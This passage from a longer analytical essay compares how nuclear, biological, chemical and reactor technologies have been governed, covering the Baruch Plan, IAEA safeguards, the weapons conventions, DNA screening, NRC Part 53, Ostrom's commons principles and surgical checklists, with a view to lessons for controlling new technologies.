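No one has yet used the rule to choose, in advance, a control that then worked for a new technology. All 29 episodes that Vaynman and Volpe coded had already happened. Their forecast for AI is about the future, but it predicts failure, which is likely in arms control whether or not the rule is right. Chemical and biological weapons are also a problem for the rule, because they match on both features but ended up with different controls. Adding deployment incentives as a third feature might explain the difference, but each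 added feature brings the rule closer to a list of individual cases.

For now, the evidence supports a limited version of the conditional view. A technology's features are a fairly good guide to which controls will fail. For example, counting stocks will not contain something that people can copy, and states will resist intrusive inspections of something they use everywhere. Features are less helpful for choosing among the remaining controls. A designer also has to decide what counts as the technology before applying any rule. Katzke and Futerman reached a different answer from Vaynman and Volpe largely because they asked about one kind of AI project instead of AI as a whole.

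## How did nuclear technology and biotechnology come to be governed so differently?

Early in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its State Department asked five consultants how the world could use atomic energy without an arms race. This gave them a rare chance to design an institution before any rival had the weapon. The consultants were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb; David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority; and three business executives. After about seven weeks, they proposed a plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official whose committee oversaw the work.

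### A plan built on uranium

The consultants had expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses. They wrote that they had started with no preconceived solution and came to agree on a single plan by studying the facts. The most important fact was that nobody can make a nuclear explosive without uranium. Thorium can also yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both metals occur only under special geological conditions, so an authority would have a limited number of places to watch. The consultants observed that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

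Barnard and colleagues used more general reasoning to reject the then-popular proposal that states promise not to build bombs and inspectors check. Much of the work is the same for peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant was for. Guarding a single uranium enrichment plant against its own operators would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. Few able people would want such a dreary job, and an agency that only policed would soon fall behind the science. A state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to cheat first.

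The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every dangerous plant, and do the research on explosives itself. Countries could carry on the rest of the work under licence. Any uranium mine the authority did not own would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. This would make inspection far easier, because inspectors could look for operations that should not exist instead of trying to work out the intentions behind lawful ones.

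The plan complicates the idea that a technology's features determine its controls, because it would have made forbidden work much easier to distinguish from permitted work by changing the law, while uranium's properties stayed the same.

The authority also had to distinguish dangerous activities from safe ones. Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, or building the weapon. They considered medical tracers and small research reactors safe. Large power reactors were a marginal case, safe if the fuel was "denatured", meaning mixed with an isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The authority would have made that fuel, and making it would generate about as much power as using it, so the authority would have produced about half of the world's nuclear electricity.

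Some of the public thought denaturing was a complete solution. In a statement published in the US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), leading Manhattan Project scientists warned that it could not provide adequate safety alone. A country that secretly had the right separation plant could undo it in less than a year. Zaidi and Dafoe go further in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), writing that denaturing is not technically possible. That is too sweeping for uranium, since today's low-enriched reactor fuel works on much the same principle, but plutonium from ordinary power reactors can still be used to make a bomb. A design that relies on technical facts can fail if one of them is wrong. The report's consultants knew this and wanted the proposed international authority to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous activities.

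### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the consultants' design but changed how the plan would be enforced. According to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*, the consultants had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted that punishment be certain and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources and leave more of the mining to private companies.

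Bernard Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months. His proposal kept the Security Council veto and left each country to punish violators under its own laws.

Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how much uranium it had or how far its research had got. He said the United States was asking the Soviets to reveal both before it would decide whether to keep negotiating.

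In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, partly blames the plan's failure on American faith in a technical solution. Officials worked hard on what would make control effective but gave little thought to what the Soviet Union might accept. They also expected the Soviets to need between 5 and 25 years to build a bomb, so they felt able to insist on their own terms.

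A more tactful plan would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, reports that he approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946. This makes him look more flexible than his delegates had been, but he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and had good reason to look reasonable while it continued. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building it. The United States had sent most of its army home and relied on the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet forces.

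Zaidi and Dafoe therefore call the failure "overdetermined". Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival. They think even the long quarrel over the veto was irrelevant, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond with or without the Security Council.

The central technical premise has held up well, since every nuclear weapon programme has needed uranium. But this only gave an authority a way to detect violations, and neither government a reason to join. The consultants saw that rivalry would push states strongly towards the bomb. They hoped the authority would end that rivalry, but creating it required the rivals to agree first.

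### Counting plutonium

In the system that states eventually built, countries run their own dangerous plants, an arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had called "hopeless". States founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other countries that joined gave up nuclear weapons, kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and accepted international checks, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to the technology's narrow range of uses.

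The checks begin with a state telling the agency how a plant is designed. The agency then chooses the points at which to measure material going in and out, and the operator keeps accounts of it. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 790. It should have 210 left. If a count finds 208, the other 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Somebody may have taken them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

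Measurement error limits what accounting can detect at a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras and take samples. The IAEA lists tricks they have to look for, including dummy fuel, false records and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection.

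The significant quantity determines how much inspectors need to check. If a store has 200 cans that each hold 0.8 kilograms of plutonium, a state that wants 8 kilograms has to empty ten cans and fill them with something else. An inspector who opens 41 cans at random, and always recognises a fake, has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 4 kilograms were enough for a bomb, the state would need to empty only five cans, and the inspector would have to open 74 for the same chance.

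The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium, Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. He estimates that if the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so its members treat any change as a political matter. The significant quantities began as estimates of how much material it takes to build a bomb, but they now stay where they are partly because of what governments will pay for.

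The agency also sets timeliness goals for how soon it should detect the loss of a significant quantity. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time to detect a theft should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into bomb parts. The goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that July. But if the uranium is already metal, making the parts takes only seven to ten days, the same as for plutonium metal, so a state could take the uranium just after one monthly inspection and finish before the next. Seals and cameras allow earlier detection only if someone checks them in time.

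Accounts cover only the material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty in good standing, had run a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. By 2024, according to the agency's figures in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements and 137 of those also had the protocol. The agency was confident for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could vouch only for declared material.

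In 2024 the agency's inspectors made over 3,000 visits to some 1,300 sites (IAEA 2025). Coverage is thinnest in the countries that have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors checked only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea expelled its last inspectors in 2009.

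Iran has become the hardest test of the system. Shortly before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the agency defines as a significant quantity. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but had not regained full access (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors can measure a stock like Iran's, but if a government denies them access, they can only report that they no longer know where the material is, and other states have to decide what to do.

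### Two bans, one inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975 with no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors visit them. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though none has done so.

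By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. They did not stop Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, from keeping undeclared chemicals and using them. But the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a far larger scale. After signing it in 1972, the Soviet Union built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

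From 1995 to 2001, negotiators tried to give the biological convention the checks it lacked. They produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages. Members would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain other sites. A new organisation would have made random visits to declared facilities and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. The chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

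Defenders of that decision point to the biology. Chemical inspectors, like nuclear inspectors, can check quantities. For example, a country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous class of chemicals, and only for purposes such as medicine and protection. Such a limit makes no sense for something that multiplies, because ten doublings turn a gram of bacteria into a kilogram, and many species can double in less than an hour. A vaccine factory also uses much the same equipment as a weapons plant, and its operators could clean that equipment before an inspection. Some of the agents occur in nature, so finding a trace of one may not show that anyone was making weapons.

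Another explanation is political. In part, as Trager points out, governments took chemical weapons more seriously than biological ones on the battlefield. By 1972 the United States had already given up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors on its territory for weapons of any kind. Governments put off the chemical ban for two decades, and by the time they agreed on it, the Cold War was over, Moscow had accepted inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty, and the chemical industry had helped design the system. But the American drug industry fought the biological protocol, and the Bush administration, which rejected it, was wary of multilateral treaties generally.

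The political explanation fits the dates better. The basic chemistry of nerve agents hardly changed between 1972 and 1993, but in that time governments came to accept verification of a chemical weapons ban. Biology explains more about why the United States rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001. By then governments had accepted an inspectorate for chemical weapons, and the American objection that visits would miss a careful cheat was reasonable.

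After the 1991 war, UN inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers than any treaty would provide. They found that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of nutrient medium for growing microbes, far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors can therefore find something to count even in biology, at least when a programme is large, but this took them four years in a defeated country. Under a treaty that gave them weaker powers, they would probably detect large state programmes some of the time and small ones hardly ever. Whether such a treaty is worth having depends on what a government fears most.

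The convention's members returned to the subject in December 2022 and set up a working group, which SIPRI reported ended 2025 in deadlock. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details. Software might detect an odd pattern of purchases, as people did in Iraq, but it would have much less evidence to work with if a small group bought nothing unusual. The convention's next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

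### Biologists write the first rules

The rules for biological research developed separately from the treaty and very differently from the rules for nuclear research. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces both histories. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed that papers had disappeared from an American journal and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible. The US government took over the field during the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a monopoly on fissile material and made whole categories of nuclear knowledge secret from the moment anyone thought of them.

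Governments could not have taken over genetic engineering as they had nuclear technology, because biologists could do it with benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might give a dangerous microbe resistance to antibiotics or put cancer-causing genes into a harmless one. A group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University called for a pause in the research, and most scientists respected it.

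In February 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and proposed matching safety precautions to the risk of each recombinant DNA experiment. The National Institutes of Health based its June 1976 guidelines on their proposals, setting four levels of physical containment and requiring weakened strains of bacteria for riskier work. The guidelines are a good example of a conditional rule, but they covered a single field and dealt with accidents. The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda.

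The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, and others wanted a say in the rules. On the evening the government announced them, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing and threatened a complete ban. A citizens' board met twice a week that autumn. The city's ordinance of February 1977 added a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections to the federal requirements. Issues in Science and Technology argues that scientists' self-policing was only a small part of what made the outcome responsible, and credits public participation with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. The city's universities would have given it a strong start anyway, but the ordinance plainly did not drive the industry away.

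From 1978 the National Institutes of Health relaxed many of the precautions, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. The agency could do this by amending its own guidelines, whereas changing the limits in a treaty would have required the consent of rival governments.

The control of synthetic DNA started with companies instead of scientists. In 2009, several large manufacturers formed a consortium and agreed to screen their customers and compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. American guidance issued in 2010 recommended this screening but did not require it, and covered sequences of at least 200 base pairs (the paired "letters" of DNA).

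In 2024 the Biden administration gave the guidance some force by requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened, starting in 2025. The minimum length to be screened would fall to 50 letters in October 2026, so that customers could not avoid screening by ordering shorter pieces. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed without a new version, and American suppliers entered 2026 with no settled federal standard. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, and a Senate bill from early 2026 would require screening by law in the United States.

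Voluntary screening of DNA orders has gaps. In 2023 a group at MIT, with the FBI's approval, sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of them filled the order. A legal duty to screen would stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones, but the disguised orders also got past companies that did screen. Lawmakers would also have to specify how well the screening must work and pay someone to test it.

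### One rulebook for every reactor?

Nuclear and biological controls differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of technology. American reactor licensing provides a narrower test, because the reactor design changes while the country, the regulator and the basic danger stay the same.

Nearly all American power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges that it wrote its licensing requirements mainly for them. One rule, for example, limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit during an accident. That limit makes sense for a light-water reactor, but not for a reactor that has no tubes because its fuel is dissolved in molten salt. Developers of such designs had to ask for exemptions and negotiate substitute requirements one at a time.

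In 2019 Congress told the commission to write a "technology-inclusive" alternative. The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC ready to roll out new fast-track licensing for emerging nuclear technology* (2026) describes it as the first new set of rules for approving reactors since 1989.

The NRC's Part 53 replaces many instructions about equipment with standards for results. A limit on the radiation that could reach people outside the fence can apply to any reactor, whether its coolant is water, gas or molten salt. The rule also lets developers base more of the design and operation on an analysis of risks, matches security requirements to the danger, and allows licensing in stages. The agency expects approvals to become faster and cheaper.

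Applicants now have to supply the details that used to be in the rules. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a law firm's guide, warns that developers must build robust risk models and demonstrate that their designs meet the standards. Each developer in effect writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the reactor is acceptably safe for its stated use. The engineer with the molten-salt reactor no longer needs an exemption from a rule about metal tubes, but still has to work out everything that could go wrong with molten salt.

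The approach has drawn criticism from both sides. While the commission was drafting the rule, industry groups complained that it was longer and more burdensome than the old ones and relied too much on elaborate risk calculations. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has long argued that regulators should not relax requirements for new designs because of safety claims untested in operation. His objection is more serious for anyone who wants to copy the approach. At Three Mile Island, the operators of a light-water reactor faced a combination of failures that nobody had foreseen. Light-water reactors now have decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, but a developer's model of a reactor that has never run will include only the failures that someone has imagined.

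A general rule about accidents also does not address other dangers, such as weapons proliferation. Many advanced reactors would use uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, the level at which the IAEA begins to treat it more strictly. Moore cites an article by Lyman on the risk that such fuel could help someone build a weapon. Part 53 may be able to treat water-cooled and molten-salt reactors alike, but safeguards inspectors cannot, because they count fuel rods in the first and have to measure a circulating liquid in the second.

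Part 53 is too new to judge by its results, and developers can still use the older rules instead. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that it arrived during a "wholesale revision" of the commission's regulations that the president had ordered, so parts of it may soon change. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes a companion proposal under which developers could rely on earlier government authorisation and testing of a design. That could save time if the tests covered the same conditions as commercial use. To check this, the commission's reviewers would have to understand each new reactor about as well as its builders do, as the consultants of 1946 required of anyone seeking to control atomic energy.

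## Do design principles found in one field hold in another?

Under Part 53, one rulebook covers several kinds of reactor. Applying a lesson from one field to a completely different one is more ambitious, but people who design controls for dangerous technologies do it routinely because they have so few cases of their own. The most thoroughly tested of these lessons come from fishing villages, irrigation canals and communal forests.

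### Eight principles from fisheries and forests

The ecologist Garrett Hardin was wrong about many real pastures when he argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will destroy it. He deduced this from incentives. A herder who adds a cow to a common pasture gets all of the benefit and bears only part of the harm from overgrazing, so Hardin concluded that all the herders would add cows and ruin the pasture unless the state controlled it or somebody owned it.

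Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, studied communities that had avoided this outcome. She describes her method in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). She and her colleagues collected case studies by historians, anthropologists, engineers and others, some about communities that had managed a resource for centuries and some about communities that had failed. She spent weeks looking for specific rules that the survivors shared and thought she was "a dope" for not finding any. She then looked for more general regularities, and checked that the failures did not have them too. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight:

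1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness or number of offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
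7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small organisations work within larger ones.

Most of these principles describe functions that the surviving institutions had in common. The tools and parameters those institutions used differed from place to place, which is why the search for shared rules had failed.

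The fifth principle puzzled Ostrom, because in many successful communities the first fine was far too small to deter anyone by the usual calculation. She concluded that the fine's main purpose was to inform people. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else learns that the monitoring works, so people who are willing to obey as long as others do will continue to.

A designer who reasoned only from self-interest would probably have missed the value of a lenient first penalty. Such a penalty is safe enough in a fishing village because one person's extra catch does little harm, but a laboratory's first offence may be catastrophic if it releases a dangerous pathogen.

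### How well the principles hold up

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás scored 91 later studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, but nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which means that much of the criticism came from people who had not tested the principles on cases.

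They also coded 77 individual cases, splitting three of the principles in two. The table shows how often each condition was present in successful and failed cases, counting only cases with enough information to tell.

| Condition | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
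| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Recognition by outside governments | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
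| Nested organisations | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common among the successes, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for all but nested organisations. Having accountable monitors distinguished successes from failures much better than simply having monitors did.

The table probably makes the principles look somewhat better than they are. The cases were not a random sample, and a researcher who visits a thriving fishery may look harder for the reasons it thrives. The condition of a resource can also affect how people manage it. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests that found forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards when their forests were already in trouble.

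Support for the principles was similar for forests, fisheries and irrigation, with average scores between 3.67 and 3.92. This is good evidence that the principles carry over from one natural resource to another, although similar averages can hide differences in which principles matter for each resource.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, looked for differences between irrigation systems, forests and fisheries. They recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success, which required peace and trust among users as well as a healthy resource. Successful cases averaged 8.7 of the 11 conditions, and failures averaged 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six conditions, 30 per cent of irrigation systems, 20 per cent of forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Among those with more than nine, the figures were 86, 83 and 100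 per cent.

Baggio and colleagues then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that treats each case as a combination of conditions and looks for combinations that go with success. Rules that suit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions were important for all three resources. The importance of other conditions depended on the resource. Limits on who may take part matter more when the resource moves, as tuna do, and monitoring matters more when it stays in place, as a forest does. They conclude that the presence or absence of any single principle reveals very little.

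Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information. To see how much the gaps mattered, Baggio and colleagues reran the analysis twice, first treating every condition with missing data as absent, then treating each as present. Fisheries had the most gaps, so the findings about them are the least secure.

If this pattern is real, the conditional view is right about fish and trees, because a few rules hold everywhere and the rest depend partly on a feature of the resource. Ostrom had come to a similar position by 2007, when her article *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* warned against prescribing any single arrangement for all environmental problems. She wanted researchers to examine each case before recommending an arrangement, as doctors examine a patient before choosing a treatment, and she listed about 50 variables for them to consider. Fifty yes-or-no variables can combine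 in more than a quadrillion ways, so if they all mattered everywhere, no general rules would be left. Ostrom expected only some of them to matter in any one place, but most of the effort goes into identifying which ones.

### From local resources to new technologies

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asked whether the eight principles also apply to global resources, such as the climate, and to the risks of emerging technologies. Berge and van Laerhoven (2011), in *Governing the Commons for two decades*, summarise the reason for including technologies, which is that a technology's users can create a "common-pool hazard", a risk to people who do not use it.

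Stern concludes that one principle, drawing boundaries around the users or the resource, makes little sense for the atmosphere, which everyone uses. He thinks that matching rules to conditions may apply, though the relevant conditions are hard to specify for a whole planet. The other six principles apply, but they are harder to put into practice and some need rewording.

The main difficulty is that those who cause the harm are often not those who suffer it. Villagers who overfish damage their own livelihoods, so they have a reason to write strict rules. But the major users of a global resource can push most of the damage onto other countries or later generations. If they write their own rules, as Ostrom's seventh principle allows, they may write weak ones. They are also best placed to monitor themselves, but have a reason to underreport. Stern therefore wants monitors to be independent of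 the users and to answer to everyone affected. He also wants the affected parties to help make the rules, as Cambridge's citizens' board did for recombinant DNA in 1976.

He adds four principles:

- invest in science;
- combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation;
- plan for institutions to change;
- involve several types of institution.

*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that findings about villages are relevant to international cooperation because the problem has a similar logic at both scales. This is true of monitoring, since rivals of any size want to know whether the others are cheating. It is less true of motives, because a village and a group of governments face the same logic only if the members of each are harmed by their own excesses.

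Scale also changes how a group can make decisions. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom et al., 1999) called for reassessing how generally the theory of shared resources applies. It noted that global agreements depend on voluntary consent, so any government can hold out for special terms. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention cannot overrule one stubborn state the way a village can usually overrule one stubborn fisherman.

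### When experience cannot teach

Ostrom's communities improved their rules by trial and error. A village that sets its fishing season too long sees smaller catches within a few years and can shorten the season. Stern gives four reasons why people cannot learn this way about global resources. Some damage is permanent on a human timescale, the systems are too complicated for most users to understand, those systems keep changing, and we have no other planet to compare with ours.

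New technologies have the same problems, and they are often more severe. Wiener's *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) distinguishes ordinary shared-resource problems, which societies can learn to solve through experience, from rare catastrophic risks, which people tend to misperceive and mismanage. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* adds that the largest catastrophes may be far worse than any on record, which makes past losses a poor guide to future ones.

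A good safety record can prove little. Suppose that 100 laboratories work with a dangerous pathogen for ten years, or 1,000 laboratory-years in total, and none lets it escape. If the true risk were 0.3 per cent per laboratory per year, the chance of such a record would still be about 5 per cent (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, then, the record cannot rule out a risk that would produce an escape among them every three or four years on average.

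Suppose the laboratories changed their methods two years ago, so only the last 200 laboratory-years are relevant. The same reasoning then cannot rule out a risk of 1.5 per cent, or three escapes every two years. A safety record is weaker evidence the faster the technology changes. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern similarly observe in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* that local institutions have sustained resources for centuries in stable communities but often fail when change is rapid.

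Most of Stern's additions substitute for experience. Scientists can find some dangers before anyone is harmed, and an institution designed to change its rules can do so when the evidence arrives. But the research and the institution both need money and attention from people who have not yet seen anything go wrong.

Some industries that run dangerous technologies resemble a village more than Stern's general verdict suggests. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police themselves. Joseph Rees describes it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The companies were hostages of each other because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all. Experienced staff from other companies help inspect each plant, and the institute grades it. The chief executives hear the grades in front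 of their peers, and a bad grade can raise a company's insurance costs.

This arrangement has clear membership, monitors drawn from the users, and penalties that begin with embarrassment. American reactors became more reliable over the following decades, though the institute's effect is hard to separate from that of a government regulator that could shut plants down. The boundary principle worked because only a few dozen companies ran reactors and everyone knew who they were. Nobody could list everyone able to alter a virus. Stern's "no" for boundaries therefore holds for accessible technologies but much less for scarce ones.

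### What treaties have in common

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, looked for general patterns among treaties instead of communities. *The Continent of International Law* (2016) uses a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. Random sampling matters because scholars otherwise tend to study famous treaties, which may be unusual.

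For each agreement, she identified the underlying cooperation problems. States may, for example, be tempted to cheat, be unable to observe each other's behaviour, or be unsure how the future will affect the value of the bargain. She then tested whether these problems predicted what the agreement contained.

The principles held for treaties, as tendencies rather than strict laws. Treaties are more likely to provide for monitoring when states cannot easily see what others are doing, and to include formal punishments when the temptation to cheat is strong. About half of the agreements studied have procedures for settling disputes, and these are more common when the cooperation problems are difficult. When the future is uncertain, treaties tend to have a limited duration, which lets members renegotiate once they know more. Koremenos had earlier used the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example.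 It ran for an initial 25 years because countries giving up nuclear weapons did not know how much they would lose by the bargain, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

These results support the idea of general rules, since treaties about fish and treaties about missiles can resemble each other if their members face the same problem. However, Koremenos explains what negotiators chose, not whether their choices worked. Her sample also leaves out negotiations that produced no treaty.

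Koremenos's patterns would predict monitoring in the Biological Weapons Convention, because its members could cheat in secret and had some reason to. The treaty has no monitoring, which Vaynman and Volpe's trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets may explain. Koremenos's patterns are a better guide to what a treaty needs to do than to the tools its members will accept.

### A checklist moves to new hospitals

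Pilots have used checklists since the 1930s to avoid forgetting routine steps. In the 2000s a team led by the surgeon Atul Gawande adapted the idea for the World Health Organization. The resulting surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity, check whether they have given antibiotics, introduce themselves by name and count the sponges.

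Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world and published the results in 2009. The death rate fell from 1.5 per cent among 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it to 0.8 per cent among 3,955 patients after, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Health authorities in many countries soon required or encouraged hospitals to use it.

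The Canadian province of Ontario, among other places, pressed hospitals to adopt the surgical checklist by making them publish how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after adoption in 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily have been chance, and complications hardly changed. About 690 patients died in the second period, compared with the roughly 400 who would have died if the checklist had reduced deaths in the same proportion as in the first study.

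Lucian Leape, a doctor who studied medical errors, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but staff could tick the boxes without getting the surgeon to stop and listen. Researchers in the original study had trained local teams and helped them introduce the checklist, whereas Ontario did not require hospitals to train their teams.

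The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other changes or the researchers' attention could have caused some of the improvement. The death rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent in the poorer hospitals and from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent in the richer ones, where the fall could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals started from a low death rate and may have had less to gain. Three months may have been too short for new habits to form.

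Later research gives some support to Leape's explanation. In a Norwegian trial that introduced the checklist to different surgical departments in random order, the complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that included training and coaching. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent between 2010 and 2013, while the rate in other hospitals rose slightly. But hospitals that volunteer for a long programme may be better managed to begin with.

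A borrowed tool is easy to test in surgery, because doctors perform millions of similar operations and soon know which patients have died. Yet researchers still disagree about how much the surgical checklist itself achieves. A tool borrowed to prevent a rare catastrophe may never be tested this well.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

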